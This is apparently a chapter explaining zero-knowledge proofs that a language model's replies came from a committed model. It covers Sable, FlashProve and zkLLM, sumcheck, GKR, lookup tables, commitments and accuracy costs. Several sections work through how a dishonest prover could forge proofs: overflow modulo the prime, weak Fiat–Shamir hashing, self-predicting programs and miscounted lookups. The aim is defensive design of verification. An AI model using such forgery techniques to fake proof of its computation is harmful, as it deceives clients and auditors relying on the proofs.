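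Sable uses the prime 2<sup>31</sup> − 2<sup>24</sup> + 1, about 2.13 billion, because numbers of that size fit a processor's basic unit of storage and make proving fast. This leaves little room for large sums. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of up to 2<sup>15</sup> products of two 8-bit numbers. Since no product exceeds 127 × 127, the sum stays below 2<sup>29</sup>, about a quarter of the prime. Solberg works out bounds like this for every step, and the proof includes checks wherever the number formats don't guarantee the bounds. The bounds also assume that the committed weights lie between −127 and 127. Anyone can confirm this for an open model by recomputing the commitment, but the provider of a secret model would have to prove it once.

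One step in each layer rescales a sum of squares by a power of two to bring it into a standard range. If the sum is 130,050, the model should divide it by 4. A prover could instead claim to have multiplied it by 16,384. The product exceeds the prime by 32,767, so the proof's arithmetic treats it as 32,767, which is inside the standard range. Solberg built a false proof of this kind. Sable rejects it, but accepts the same proof if one bound is removed from the prover and the verifier. A different bound blocks another forgery, which changed every token that a small test model generated.

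Older systems such as zkLLM and zkGPT use primes of about 254 bits, which are large enough for any number that arises in a transformer but make each operation require more computation. Sable's small prime limits its precision. For instance, storing attention shares in 16 bits would push some sums to 2<sup>35</sup>, far larger than the prime.

### What exactness costs in accuracy

The rounding makes the integer model slightly different from the original. Solberg compared three integer models with their BF16 originals on four measures: how often both rank the same token highest when reading a set of Wikipedia articles; perplexity on the same articles, which measures how poorly a model predicts text; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

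| Model | Same top token | Rise in perplexity | MMLU, original and integer | GSM8K, original and integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3% | 8.3% | 83.2%, 81.8% | 88.6%, 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 6.6% | 81.8%, 80.4% | 93.9%, 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.7% | 1.9% | 79.6%, 78.0% | 92.7%, 91.4% |

The exam scores fall by less than two points, but the conversion loses more than the usual ways of compressing a model do. A common 8-bit floating-point version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on 95.5% of tokens, and its perplexity is only 0.7% higher. Solberg traces over a third of Sable's perplexity gap on that model to the 8-bit numbers that go into the attention scores. Using 12 bits there would remove that part of the gap but increase proving time by an estimated 30% to 68%.

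FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit original have different top tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another, according to Solberg. That is closer agreement than Sable's, but the two systems convert different models, and FlashProve's developers did not run task benchmarks.

Even small rates of disagreement add up over a reply. If Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had a 13.7% chance of disagreeing with the original at each position, independently of the others, a 20-token reply would match the original's only about one time in twenty. Models usually assign higher probability to their own replies than to encyclopaedia text, so identical replies are probably more common than that.

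The differences can also affect behaviour. On GSM8K, the integer version of Qwen3-32B opened 527 of its 1,319 answers in a chatty step-by-step style, against 92 for the original, and Solberg attributes most of its lower score to this unintended change. A laboratory that tested only the original for honesty cannot assume that its findings apply to the integer version.

### The model that has to answer

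Sable's proof covers only the integer model, not the original checkpoint. Solberg therefore insists that the server run the integer model, and wrote software to do so. On one graphics processor, the software generates 27.5 tokens per second for a single request, slightly more than the 8-bit floating-point version. With 32 requests at once, it generates tokens at 79% of that version's speed and takes 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

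Song expects providers to keep their floating-point software and objects that the integer model "is not what runs". An honest provider would then sometimes fail to prove a genuine reply, because the floating-point and integer models chose different tokens. These failures would leak information, since they depend on activations that the provider wants to keep secret.

*FlashProve-Next* instead commits the provider to a permitted rounding error for each operation. The prover records the floating-point run, and the proof recomputes a random sample of its steps from the recorded inputs, so errors cannot build up from one step to the next. In tests on five models, Song found no false rejections among 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplications and 1.96 million rows from other operations. But the guarantee is much weaker than Sable's. At the default settings, a provider could skip or falsify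 just under half of the computation and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples and a longer proof.

With an exact proof, the buying agent has to make sure that the integer model makes the decisions. Suppose the supplier's agent negotiates and takes orders with its usual floating-point model, and the operator runs the integer model only when a buyer asks for a proof. The proofs would be valid, but they would be about a different model from the one that decided what to ship.

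## Proving a transformer's arithmetic: sumcheck and lookup tables

Most of the arithmetic in a forward pass is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two *n* by *n* matrices *A* and *B* takes *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications by the ordinary method, but checking a claimed product *C* takes far fewer. In a method that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s, the verifier picks a random column of *n* numbers, *v*, and tests whether

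*A*(*Bv*) = *Cv*.

This takes about 3*n*<sup>2</sup> multiplications. If *n* is 5,120, the width of Qwen2.5-32B, that is 79 million multiplications instead of 134 billion.

Take these three matrices, with each inner bracket holding one row:

*A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], *C* = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

With *v* = (2, 3), *Bv* is (28, 38), and multiplying that by *A* gives (104, 236). *Cv* is also (104, 236), so the check passes. If a dishonest prover changes the 50 in *C* to 51, *Cv* becomes (104, 239) and the check fails. In arithmetic modulo 97, the check misses this error only if the second number in *v* happens to be 0, a one in 97 chance.

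The buying agent can't use this check directly because the check requires all three matrices. In a transformer layer, *A* would hold activations and *B* would hold secret weights. The agent needs one that uses only a few numbers from each matrix.

### Turning a matrix into a polynomial

The solution is to describe each matrix by a polynomial and ask for the polynomial's value at a random point. Number the rows and columns of *C* from 0, and write *x* for the row and *y* for the column. The multilinear extension of *C* is the polynomial that equals the right entry whenever *x* and *y* are 0 or 1, and in which no variable has a power above one. Only one polynomial fits this description:

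*C*(*x*, *y*) = 19(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) + 22(1 − *x*)*y* + 43*x*(1 − *y*) + 50*xy* = 19 + 24*x* + 3*y* + 4*xy*.

Setting *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 gives 43, the first entry of the second row. The polynomial is also defined at points that correspond to no entry. At (2, 3) it equals 19 + 48 + 9 + 24 = 100, which is 3 modulo 97.

Such values are useful because they usually depend on every entry. For example, changing 50 to 51 adds *xy* to the polynomial, so the value at (2, 3) rises by 6. If two tables differ anywhere, the probability that their extensions agree at a random point is at most the number of variables divided by the size of the field, which is 2/97 here.

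Larger matrices need more variables, because the row and column numbers are written in binary with one variable per digit. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 8,192 columns has 33.6 million entries but only 25 variables. Two parties can therefore compare two such matrices by comparing one number, and in a large enough field they will almost never miss a difference.

### The sumcheck protocol

The extensions of the other two matrices are *A*(*x*, *k*) = 1 + 2*x* + *k* and *B*(*k*, *y*) = 5 + 2*k* + *y*, where *k* numbers the columns of *A* and the rows of *B*. By the definition of matrix multiplication,

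*C*(*x*, *y*) = *A*(*x*, 0)*B*(0, *y*) + *A*(*x*, 1)*B*(1, *y*)

whenever *x* and *y* are 0 or 1. Both sides are multilinear in *x* and *y*, so the equation also holds everywhere else. At (2, 3) the right side is 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100, the same as the left.

A real layer has thousands of terms in this sum instead of two. Sumcheck, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, reduces a claim about the whole sum to a claim about one random point. In the example, the prover claims that the sum is 100, and the protocol has four steps:

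1. The prover replaces *k* by a variable *X* and sends the polynomial *g*(*X*) = (5 + *X*)(8 + 2*X*) = 40 + 18*X* + 2*X*<sup>2</sup>.
2. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) equals the claimed sum. It gets 40 + 60 = 100.
3. The verifier picks a random challenge, say 5, and computes *g*(5) = 40 + 90 + 50 = 180.
4. The verifier compares this with *A*(2, 5) × *B*(5, 3), which is 10 × 18 = 180.

The verifier works modulo 97, where 180 is 83, but the comparison comes out the same.

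Suppose the prover has changed 50 to 51. The claimed value at (2, 3) is then 106, and the honest polynomial fails step 2 because it still gives 100. The prover could instead send 43 + 18*X* + 2*X*<sup>2</sup>, which gives the required 43 + 63 = 106. But at the challenge this polynomial equals 183, so the comparison in step 4 fails. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so whatever the prover sends, at most two of the 97 possible challenges let the false claim pass.

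A longer sum takes one round for each binary digit of *k*. In each round the prover sends a polynomial in one variable, with all the later variables summed out. The verifier checks it against the value left by the previous round and picks a new challenge. A sum of 5,120 terms, padded with zeros to 8,192, takes 13 rounds. Each polynomial is quadratic and can be sent as three numbers, so the prover sends 39 numbers.

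The last step still requires one value of *A*'s extension and one of *B*'s. If the matrices are secret, the prover supplies these values and must also prove that they are correct. The verifier can check the value for the weights against the provider's commitment, if that type of commitment lets the prover prove the extension's value at any point.

### Why the field has to be large

A false claim survives sumcheck with a probability of at most

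*nd* / |*F*|,

where *n* is the number of rounds, *d* is the highest power of any variable, and |*F*| is the number of elements in the field. Sumcheck with 13 rounds and quadratic polynomials has an error of at most 26/|*F*|. With 97 elements that is more than a quarter, so the proof would be nearly worthless.

Sable's prime would bring the error down to one in 82 million. That is still too high because the challenges come from a hash function, so a dishonest prover can change its messages slightly and retry in private until it gets a favourable challenge. Solberg also counts about 506,000 challenges it could exploit in one proof for 4,096 tokens.

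Sable therefore draws its challenges for these steps from a much larger field. Each element is made of four numbers modulo the prime, much as a complex number is made of two real numbers, and the field has its own rule for multiplication. It has about 2<sup>124</sup> elements, so the error of the 13-round example falls below 2<sup>−119</sup>. The weights and activations stay in the small field.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a prime of about 2<sup>255</sup> throughout *zkLLMPoT*, so they don't need a second field. Their system is designed to prove how well a committed model does on texts that an auditor chooses after the commitment. They calculate that each sumcheck's error is below 2<sup>−248</sup>. The model's size hardly affects this figure, since doubling a table adds only one round.

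### The low cost of proving a matrix product

Sumcheck adds little work for a prover that has already multiplied the matrices. The random point fixes the row variables of *A* and the column variables of *B*, which reduces *A* to a single row of *n* numbers and *B* to a single column. Each reduction takes one pass over *n*<sup>2</sup> numbers, and the sumcheck then involves only two lists of length *n*. Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, proved that the extra work is proportional to *n*<sup>2</sup>, whichever multiplication method the prover uses. Since the ordinary method takes *n*<sup>3</sup> steps, the extra work shrinks relative to the multiplication as the matrices grow.

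One of the large matrix multiplications in Qwen2.5-32B's MLP turns 5,120 numbers per token into 27,648. For 4,096 tokens, this takes about 580 billion multiplications. The two reductions need about 163 million, or about 3,600 times fewer. The difference in time is smaller, because graphics processors have special circuits for multiplying 8-bit numbers but none for multiplying elements of a large field.

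The saving also depends on proving many tokens together. A model writing a reply one token at a time uses each weight about once per token. A separate proof for each token would also go through every weight, so it would save nothing. Solberg's prover waits until the reply is complete, then runs a single forward pass over the prompt and reply. This gives the same scores as generating the tokens one by one, because each position depends only on the tokens before it.

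Freivalds' check also adds only about *n*<sup>2</sup> work, but Thaler considers sumcheck much better suited to long computations with many matrix products, such as a transformer's.

### From the reply back to the prompt

Besides proving that every layer multiplied correctly, the prover must show that each layer's input was the previous layer's output. The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, does this by working backwards through the layers.

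Suppose the verifier has a claim that the extension of the last layer's output has a certain value at a random point. Sumcheck turns this into a claim about the layer's weights and a claim about its input. That input is the previous layer's output, so the next sumcheck starts from the second claim. Once this process has worked back through the first layer, the remaining claims are about the prompt, which the verifier can evaluate itself, and committed data.

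Some steps don't need a sumcheck. For example, each layer of a transformer adds its result to the row it received. The extension of a sum of two tables is the sum of their extensions, so the prover only has to split the claimed value into two parts that add up to it.

The chain is sound because, if the claim about the output is false, at least one new claim at each step is also false unless the verifier's challenge happens to hit one of the few values that hide the error. Barring such a hit, a false claim eventually reaches the prompt or a commitment, where a direct check exposes it. Liang and colleagues stress that the verifier must compare the claims between layers. The claim that one layer leaves about its input must have the same point and value as the claim that the previous layer justifies about its output. Otherwise the prover would have only unrelated proofs about separate layers.

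Peng and colleagues attribute the popularity of sumcheck and GKR for neural networks to this fit with layered computation. Thaler reports that a simple implementation of the GKR prover takes time proportional to the cube of the number of operations. Later work reduced this to nearly linear time, and Thaler removed the remaining logarithmic factor for computations with a regular structure. In his tests, the improved prover was at least 200 times faster than the previous implementation and took less than ten times as long as a program that only computed the answer.

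Working backwards makes memory harder to manage, because the model produces activations from the first layer to the last and the proof uses them in reverse. Sable's prover goes through the model twice. On the way forward, it commits to each layer's activations and keeps only the rows that pass from one layer to the next. On the way back, it recomputes everything else one layer at a time, so it never has to hold all at once the several terabytes of intermediate values in a proof for 16,384 tokens.

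*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs through commitments to the activations between layers, instead of passing claims from one layer to the next.

### Steps that are not polynomials

Sumcheck is practical only for polynomials of low degree, because the prover has to compute and send more in each round as the degree rises. Matrix products have degree two, but a transformer also has steps that do not have a low degree, including softmax, normalisation, activation functions and all the rounding in an integer model.

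ReLU is a simple activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Modulo 97, the numbers from 49 to 96 stand for −48 to −1, so ReLU is zero at those 48 numbers and at zero itself. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere can't have more zeros than its degree, so any polynomial for ReLU has a degree of at least 49. With Sable's prime, the degree would be more than a billion, and the prover would have to send more than a billion coefficients in a single round.

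Early sumcheck systems broke each number into binary digits and proved the function digit by digit. The prover therefore had to commit to dozens of digits for each number. Most recent systems use lookup tables instead. A public table lists the function's input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used appears there.

### Proving that values come from a table

Suppose a model needs the function 8*e*<sup>−*d*</sup>, rounded to a whole number, for *d* = 0, 1 and 2. The table has three entries: (0, 8), (1, 3) and (2, 1). In the course of its computation the model looks up *d* = 1, then 0, then 1 again, so it uses the pairs (1, 3), (0, 8) and (1, 3). The prover wants to show that all three pairs are in the table without revealing which ones it used. Working modulo 97, the proof has four steps:

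1. The prover commits to the pairs it used and to how often it used each table entry. The counts are 1 for (0, 8), 2 for (1, 3) and 0 for (2, 1).
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and both sides combine each pair into one number by adding 10 times the output to the input. The table becomes 80, 31 and 12, and the pairs used become 31, 80 and 31.
3. The verifier picks another random number, say 4, and adds it to every entry. The table becomes 84, 35 and 16, and the pairs used become 35, 84 and 35.
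4. The prover shows that the sum of one fraction for each lookup equals the sum of one fraction for each table entry, weighted by the counts:

1/35 + 1/84 + 1/35 = 1/84 + 2/35 + 0/16.

In a finite field, 1/35 is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by 35. Modulo 97, that number is 61, because 61 × 35 = 2,135 = 22 × 97 + 1. Similarly, 1/84 is 82. Each side of the equation then comes to 204, which is 10 modulo 97.

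If the prover uses the false pair (1, 8) in the last lookup, the pair combines to 81, then becomes 85, and 1/85 is 8 modulo 97. The left side becomes 61 + 82 + 8 = 151, which is 54 modulo 97. The right side is 10 with the original counts and 31 if one count moves from (1, 3) to (0, 8), so neither matches the left side.

The order of the steps is essential because a prover that already knew both random numbers could claim counts of 1, 1 and 31, which also give 54. When the prover has to fix the counts before seeing the number added in step 3, the two sides are different functions of that number and can agree for at most three of its 97 possible values. The number in step 2 must also come after the commitment, because if it were 14, the false pair would combine to the same number as the genuine pair (2, 1).

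Ulrich Haböck introduced this comparison of fractions in 2022 under the name LogUp. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) presents a version called tlookup for the large arrays of a language model. The prover commits to the inverse of every entry, such as 61 for 35, and uses sumcheck to show that each inverse is correct and that the sums match. The work grows in proportion to the number of lookups, and a graphics processor can do most of it in parallel, whereas many earlier lookup arguments had to run in sequence.

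Sable avoids committing to the inverses. Its prover adds the fractions in pairs, using the rule

*a*/*b* + *c*/*d* = (*ad* + *cb*)/(*bd*),

then adds the results in pairs, and continues until one fraction is left. Each stage consists only of additions and multiplications, so GKR can prove it.

### When there are too many lookups

A prover can cheat this comparison when the number of lookups is at least as large as the prime. Suppose a prover working modulo 97 uses the false pair (1, 8) exactly 97 times. Each use adds 1/85 to the left side, for a total of 97/85. Because 97 is zero in this field, the false lookups contribute nothing and the equation still holds.

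With a 31-bit prime, this is a practical problem. Solberg's proof for 16,384 tokens makes about 720 billion lookups, more than 300 times the prime. Sable therefore divides the lookups into groups of at most 2<sup>30</sup>, about half the prime, and keeps separate counts for each group. The prover handles that proof's 726 groups in a single pass over the table by combining their counts with random coefficients. Sun and colleagues don't need to split their lookups, because no computation could make as many lookups as their 254-bit prime.

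### Softmax, normalisation and comparisons

A single table is enough for an activation function, because each output depends on one input. Sable's table for SiLU, the activation function in Qwen's MLPs, has 32,769 entries. When the inputs span a wider range, the prover can split them. Sun and colleagues combine ReLU with the rounding that precedes it, and split each number into a rounded part and a remainder. Two tables of 65,536 entries can then replace one with about 4.3 billion. NanoZK uses 16-bit tables for softmax, normalisation and activation functions, and reports that they change perplexity by less than 0.0001.

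Normalisation divides a row of activations by a measure of its size. The prover uses sumcheck to prove the sum of squares, then looks up one over its square root. This lookup happens once per row, but the prover also has to prove that each entry was rounded correctly.

Softmax is harder because each attention share depends on all the scores in its row, and a table covering every possible row would be impossibly large. Sable's integer model subtracts each score in a row from the highest one, so the prover must show that the score it used as the maximum is the highest. The exponential table lists only differences from 0 to about 8.4 million. If some other score were higher, its difference would be negative, which the field represents as a number close to the prime, outside the table's range. A further lookup shows that the claimed maximum is one of the scores.

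Sun and colleagues find no maximum. Their prover shifts each row by an amount that makes the exponentials sum to 1. Computing this shift involves a logarithm, which would be difficult to prove, so the verifier only checks that the results do sum to 1, within a tolerance. To keep the tables small, the prover splits each exponent into digits and multiplies the results:

*e*<sup>−2.37</sup> = *e*<sup>−2</sup> × *e*<sup>−0.3</sup> × *e*<sup>−0.07</sup>.

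With decimal digits, three tables of ten entries can replace one table of a thousand. The real system uses five tables of 65,536 entries. Because of the tolerance, the proof doesn't fix the attention shares to the last digit. Solberg counts this as a difference from Sable, where only one result can pass.

The same kind of lookup proves that the model chose the right token. With greedy decoding, the prover subtracts every other token's score from the chosen token's score and shows that each difference appears in a table of non-negative numbers. This takes one lookup for each token in the vocabulary, at every position in the reply.

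Combining tables with multilinear extensions can give a dishonest prover new ways to cheat. For example, Sable's integer model divides a row by a power of two to fit it into 8 bits. To show that a smaller divisor wouldn't be enough, the prover points to an entry that would still be too large. It gives the entry's position in binary, and the entry's value is the row's extension evaluated at that position. Suppose the row is 19, 22, whose extension is 19 + 3*y*, where *y* is the position. If the prover could give the position as 75, the extension would return 244, which is 50 modulo 97, although the row contains no 50. Sable's proofs therefore check that every digit of the position is 0 or 1.

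### Where the time goes

When a model answers a short prompt, it spends most of its arithmetic on multiplying activations by weights. In a proof, this becomes one of the smaller costs. Liang and colleagues measured each operation separately for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 512 tokens:

| Operation | Proving time |
|---|---|
| Multiplications by weights | 4.1 to 6.0 seconds |
| Normalisation | 2.6 to 3.1 seconds |
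| Activation functions | 3.0 to 5.0 seconds |
| Matrix products for the attention scores | 4.6 to 10.3 seconds |
| Softmax | 56% to 64% of the total |

The total was 41 to 59 seconds, so multiplication by weights accounted for only about a tenth. Liang and colleagues obtained these totals by adding up benchmarks on artificial data, not by timing a complete proof. The figures are therefore better evidence of how the proving times of different operations compare than of how long a real proof would take. In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) also attribute substantial overhead to the large number of non-linear operations.

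Proving softmax takes so much computation because attention compares every token with all the earlier ones. In OPT-1.3B, one of the four models, each layer has 32 attention heads, which are separate attention calculations run in parallel. With 512 tokens, each head has 512 × 512 scores, so each layer has 8.4 million. Each score needs several lookups because the prover splits the exponents into digits.

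Sable needs only one exponential lookup per score and skips the half of the score square that would compare tokens with later ones. Its running time is spread more evenly. In Solberg's profile, the backward pass through a layer took about 0.9 seconds for 4,096 tokens. Preparing data outside the sumchecks took 0.27 seconds of that, the MLP's lookups and constraints took 0.13, those for softmax took 0.12, and combining the claims about committed data took 0.10.

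Rounding accounts for many of Sable's lookups. Each time the integer model rounds a number, the proof needs about two lookups, one for the remainder and one to keep the result in range. A proof for 4,096 tokens requires 108 billion lookups, or about 26 million per token. The exponentials in softmax account for only about a fifth of them.

This changes as the context gets longer. Four times as many tokens mean four times as many activations to round but sixteen times as many attention scores. At 16,384 tokens, Sable makes about 44 million lookups per token, and nearly half are exponentials. The softmax part of each layer's backward pass takes 1.25 seconds, about ten times as long as before. Proving one text of 16,384 tokens takes 1.57 times as long as proving four texts of 4,096 tokens together. Sun and colleagues also found that text length affects the proving time for attention more than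 model size does.

Using fewer weights per token doesn't remove this work. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts, a model that divides each MLP into many small ones and uses only a few for each token. Its proofs need about a third as many lookups as those of Qwen3-32B, a model of similar size that uses all its weights. But every token still attends to all earlier ones, and at 16,384 tokens the exponentials in attention make up more than half of the lookups. If the supplier's agent has a long negotiation history in its prompt, most of the work of proving its next reply will come from attention.

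## Making the proof short, private and hard to forge

After the sumchecks and lookups, the buying agent still has to check a few claims about secret data, such as the value of the weights' extension at a random point. The protocol also needs a live exchange, and its messages would gradually reveal the weights. Designers add more cryptography to turn the protocol into a file that anyone can check without learning the secret data, but this cryptography relies on further assumptions.

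### Opening a commitment at a single point

A polynomial commitment lets a prover fix a table of numbers and later prove the value of the table's extension at any point. A plain Merkle tree can't do this efficiently, because that value usually depends on every entry. Sable and FlashProve therefore encode the table with a Reed–Solomon code before hashing it. The code treats the entries as the coefficients of a polynomial and lists that polynomial's values at more points than it has coefficients.

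Take the matrix *C* from the last section, with entries 19, 22, 43 and 50. The prover evaluates 19 + 22*X* + 43*X*<sup>2</sup> + 50*X*<sup>3</sup> modulo 97 at eight points, which form pairs of opposite sign:

| Point | 1 | −1 | 22 | −22 | 33 | −33 | 47 | −47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 37 | 87 | 39 | 10 | 64 | 23 | 11 | 75 |

The prover builds its Merkle tree over these eight values. The encodings of two different tables agree in at most three of the eight places, so even a small change to the table changes most of its encoding.

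Suppose the prover has to show that the extension equals 3 at row 2 and column 3. It can get there by folding the table in half twice. Setting the column to 3 turns the first row into 28 and the second into 64. Setting the row to 2 turns those two numbers into 100, which is 3 modulo 97. The encoding folds along with the table. The half-size table (28, 64) has an encoding of four values, and each of them depends on only two of the original eight. For example, the values at 1 and −1 have a half-sum of 62 and a half-difference of −25, or 72, and

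62 + 3 × (72 − 62) = 92,

which is the value of 28 + 64*X* at 1. The prover commits to the folded encoding too. The verifier then picks random places, asks for the values there with their Merkle paths, and checks that they fold correctly. In practice the prover folds with fresh random numbers, and a small sumcheck links them to the requested point.

Each Sable proof opens 153 random places in every column of weights. The proofs for Solberg's three models take up between 111 and 500 megabytes.

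The other main family of commitments uses points on an elliptic curve. Adding a point *G* to itself *s* times is easy, but nobody has published a practical way to find *s* from the result. In the best-known scheme, KZG, a setup ceremony produces a public list of *G*, *sG*, *s*<sup>2</sup>*G* and so on for a secret number *s*. From this list the prover can compute *f*(*s*)*G* for any polynomial *f* without knowing *s*, and that single point, often 48 bytes long, is the commitment. If *f*(*z*) = *v*, then *f*(*X*) − *v* is a multiple of *X* − *z*. To prove this, the prover sends a commitment to the quotient, and the verifier checks the multiplication at *X* = *s* without learning *s*.

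An opening is also a single point, however large the polynomial. But anyone who kept *s* could open a commitment to any value. To prevent this, many people usually run the ceremony together, and *s* stays secret as long as one of them is honest. Other curve-based schemes need no such secret but have somewhat longer openings. zkLLM uses elliptic curves, and its proofs for models with 13 billion weights are under 200 kilobytes, about a hundredth the size of FlashProve's.

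### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

Cryptographers call the replacement of live challenges by hashes the Fiat–Shamir transform. Sable's prover derives about a million challenges per proof this way.

If a single attempt at the interactive protocol succeeds with probability ε, a prover that retries in private and computes *Q* hashes succeeds with probability at most about *Q*ε. Solberg puts ε at 2<sup>−103</sup> for Sable, so a prover that computed 2<sup>60</sup> hashes would have at most about a one in nine trillion chance of success. That figure includes a proof of work. Before the prover learns which places it must open, it has to find an input whose hash meets a condition that only one in a billion inputs meets, and it has to repeat that search for each retry.

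The hash must cover everything the prover could still change. In the last section's sumcheck example, a prover that had changed 50 to 51 failed at the end because its polynomial gave 183, but *A*(2, 5) × *B*(5, 3) was 180. If the hash didn't cover *B*, the prover could wait for the challenge and then change the entry 8 in *B* to 41. The product would then equal 183 modulo 97, and the false proof would pass.

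Cryptographers call this mistake weak Fiat–Shamir, and *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems* (Dao, Grubbs and colleagues, 2024) presents attacks that exploit it. Auditors have found related mistakes in working software. One verifier of KZG proofs computed its last challenge without including the evaluation proofs, so a malicious prover could forge a proof for any public input until the developers fixed the verifier.

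### A program that predicts its own challenge

The Fiat–Shamir transform can make a protocol insecure even when the prover hashes everything. Cryptographers had long known of such protocols, but all of them were contrived. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) gives an attack that works on a standard GKR-based protocol, whichever hash function the designer picks.

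Suppose a program has two outputs, *a* and *b*, and the prover falsely claims that both are zero. The verifier tests the claim at a random point *r*, where the extension of the outputs is *a*(1 − *r*) + *br*. The challenge *r* is a hash of messages that the prover fixes beforehand. But a hash function is itself a computation, so the program can contain a copy of it and work out *r* in advance. If *r* is 5, the program outputs 5 and 4. The extension at 5 is then

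5 × (−4) + 4 × 5 = 0,

just as the prover claimed. The rest of the proof is honest, and the verifier accepts.

Khovratovich and colleagues also showed that for any program and any output, someone can write a second program that always behaves like the first but comes with an accepting proof of that output. Whether proofs about a program are safe therefore depends on how its author wrote it as well as what it computes.

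The attack doesn't work against the interactive protocol, because the program cannot compute the challenge. According to *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir*, it also depends on GKR not requiring the prover to commit to the intermediate steps of the computation. If the prover had to commit to every step first, the program would have to predict a hash of its own execution for the attack to work. Another defence is to choose a hash function too complex for the program to compute.

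Sable's prover commits to the activations of every layer, and its verifier takes the model's definition from a public registry, so an attacker has little to exploit there. The danger is greater for custom statements, such as the agreed test *T* that a supplier's agent might run on its own code. The supplier's agent shouldn't write the program that computes *T*.

The attack also weakens a general argument for the transform. The transform's security proofs treat the hash function as a random oracle, a perfectly random function that everyone can query. *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) warns that such idealised models can create confidence in schemes that are insecure in practice.

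### How many random checks are enough

A dishonest prover might commit to a list of values that is close to a valid encoding but isn't one. The verifier usually tests many lists at once by combining them with random multipliers, and it relies on a property called a proximity gap to ensure that errors won't cancel out. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) describes the property roughly as follows: if the combination *f* + *zg* of two lists *f* and *g* is close to a valid encoding for enough values of the multiplier *z*, then *f* and *g* are both close to valid encodings.

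The length of the proof depends on how far from valid a list can be before this property fails. Sable's code doubles the length of a table. For such a code, mathematicians have proved the property for lists with errors in up to about 29% of places. A random check then misses the errors with probability about 0.71, and 153 checks all miss them with probability about 2<sup>−76</sup>. Together with the proof of work, this accounts for most of Sable's security level. Many designers of other systems assumed that the property holds almost up to 50%. Each check would then halve the cheater's chances, and 77 checks would be enough.

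*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, November 2025) disproved several conjectures of this kind, which underpin many modern proof systems. According to zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps*, some parameter choices between the proved and the conjectured limits are now known to be unsafe. Settling the rest would be as hard as an open problem about list decoding, which concerns how many valid encodings can lie near one list. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) surveys what is still unknown.

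Brave New Coin's *Ethereum shifts focus from speed to security with new 2026 deadline* reports that the results lowered the effective security of systems that had relied on the conjectures. These systems can regain the lost security by making more checks, which makes their proofs longer. Sable uses only proved bounds, so the results don't affect its security figure.

### Hiding the weights

None of this machinery hides anything by itself. In the sumcheck example, the prover sent the polynomial 40 + 18*X* + 2*X*<sup>2</sup>, whose coefficients depend on the secret matrices. To hide them, it can add a random mask in four steps:

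1. The prover picks a random polynomial, say 11 + 60*X* + 35*X*<sup>2</sup>, and commits to it. It also states the sum of the mask's values at 0 and 1, which is 20 modulo 97.
2. The verifier picks a random multiplier, say 7.
3. The prover sends the original polynomial plus 7 times the mask, which is 20 + 50*X* + 53*X*<sup>2</sup> modulo 97.
4. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 100 + 7 × 20 = 240, or 46 modulo 97. They do.

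Because the mask is random, the polynomial in step 3 is equally likely to be any quadratic with the right sum. The verifier could have generated such a polynomial itself, which is the test for zero knowledge.

The opened places in the encoding also need protection. In the example with eight values, any four of them determine the polynomial and therefore the whole table. This is how Sable's proofs gradually leak the weights. A column of 2<sup>23</sup> weights has an encoding of 2<sup>24</sup> values, and any half of those are enough to recover every weight by solving linear equations. Each proof opens 153 random groups of four values, out of 2<sup>22</sup> groups. After *T* proofs, a client can expect to hold a fraction

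1 − *e*<sup>−153*T*/2<sup>22</sup></sup>

of the encoding, which reaches one half at the 19,000 or so proofs mentioned earlier. Several clients could get there sooner by pooling their proofs.

A provider can prevent this by adding random numbers to the table before encoding it. With two random numbers added to the four entries of *C*, any two opened values fit every possible table equally well, but a third starts to reveal information about the table. Each proof opens more places, so a commitment of this type can support only a limited number of proofs. This is presumably why one FlashProve commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests.

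The provider then has to make a new commitment to the same weights. If the new commitment also hides the weights, it will look unrelated to the old one. The buying agent would need the laboratory or a further proof to confirm that both commitments are to the model the laboratory tested.

Song designed the weight commitment in *FlashProve-Next* to avoid this problem. The prover opens the encoded weights inside a zero-knowledge proof, so the verifier never sees them, and one commitment can serve any number of replies. But Song still lists the argument for zero knowledge as open for the newest version of the prover.

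### Proving that a proof was checked

A verifier is a program, so a prover can run it on a proof and then prove that it accepted. This is called recursion. The second proof can be much smaller than the first, because checking a proof takes less computation than running the model. If the second proof is zero-knowledge, recursion also adds privacy, because the first proof can stay on the provider's machine, hidden from the client. Solberg plans to make Sable suitable for closed models this way.

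Much of the work is hashing. The verifier originally had to perform 17.8 million basic steps of the hash function BLAKE3 to check a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens. Solberg reduced this to 4.2 million and built a circuit that proves each step in 2.8 microseconds. At that rate the hashing would take about 12 seconds to prove, but the rest of the recursive prover doesn't exist yet. Many other systems use hash functions designed to be easy to prove, but Solberg avoids them because they would require an additional security assumption.

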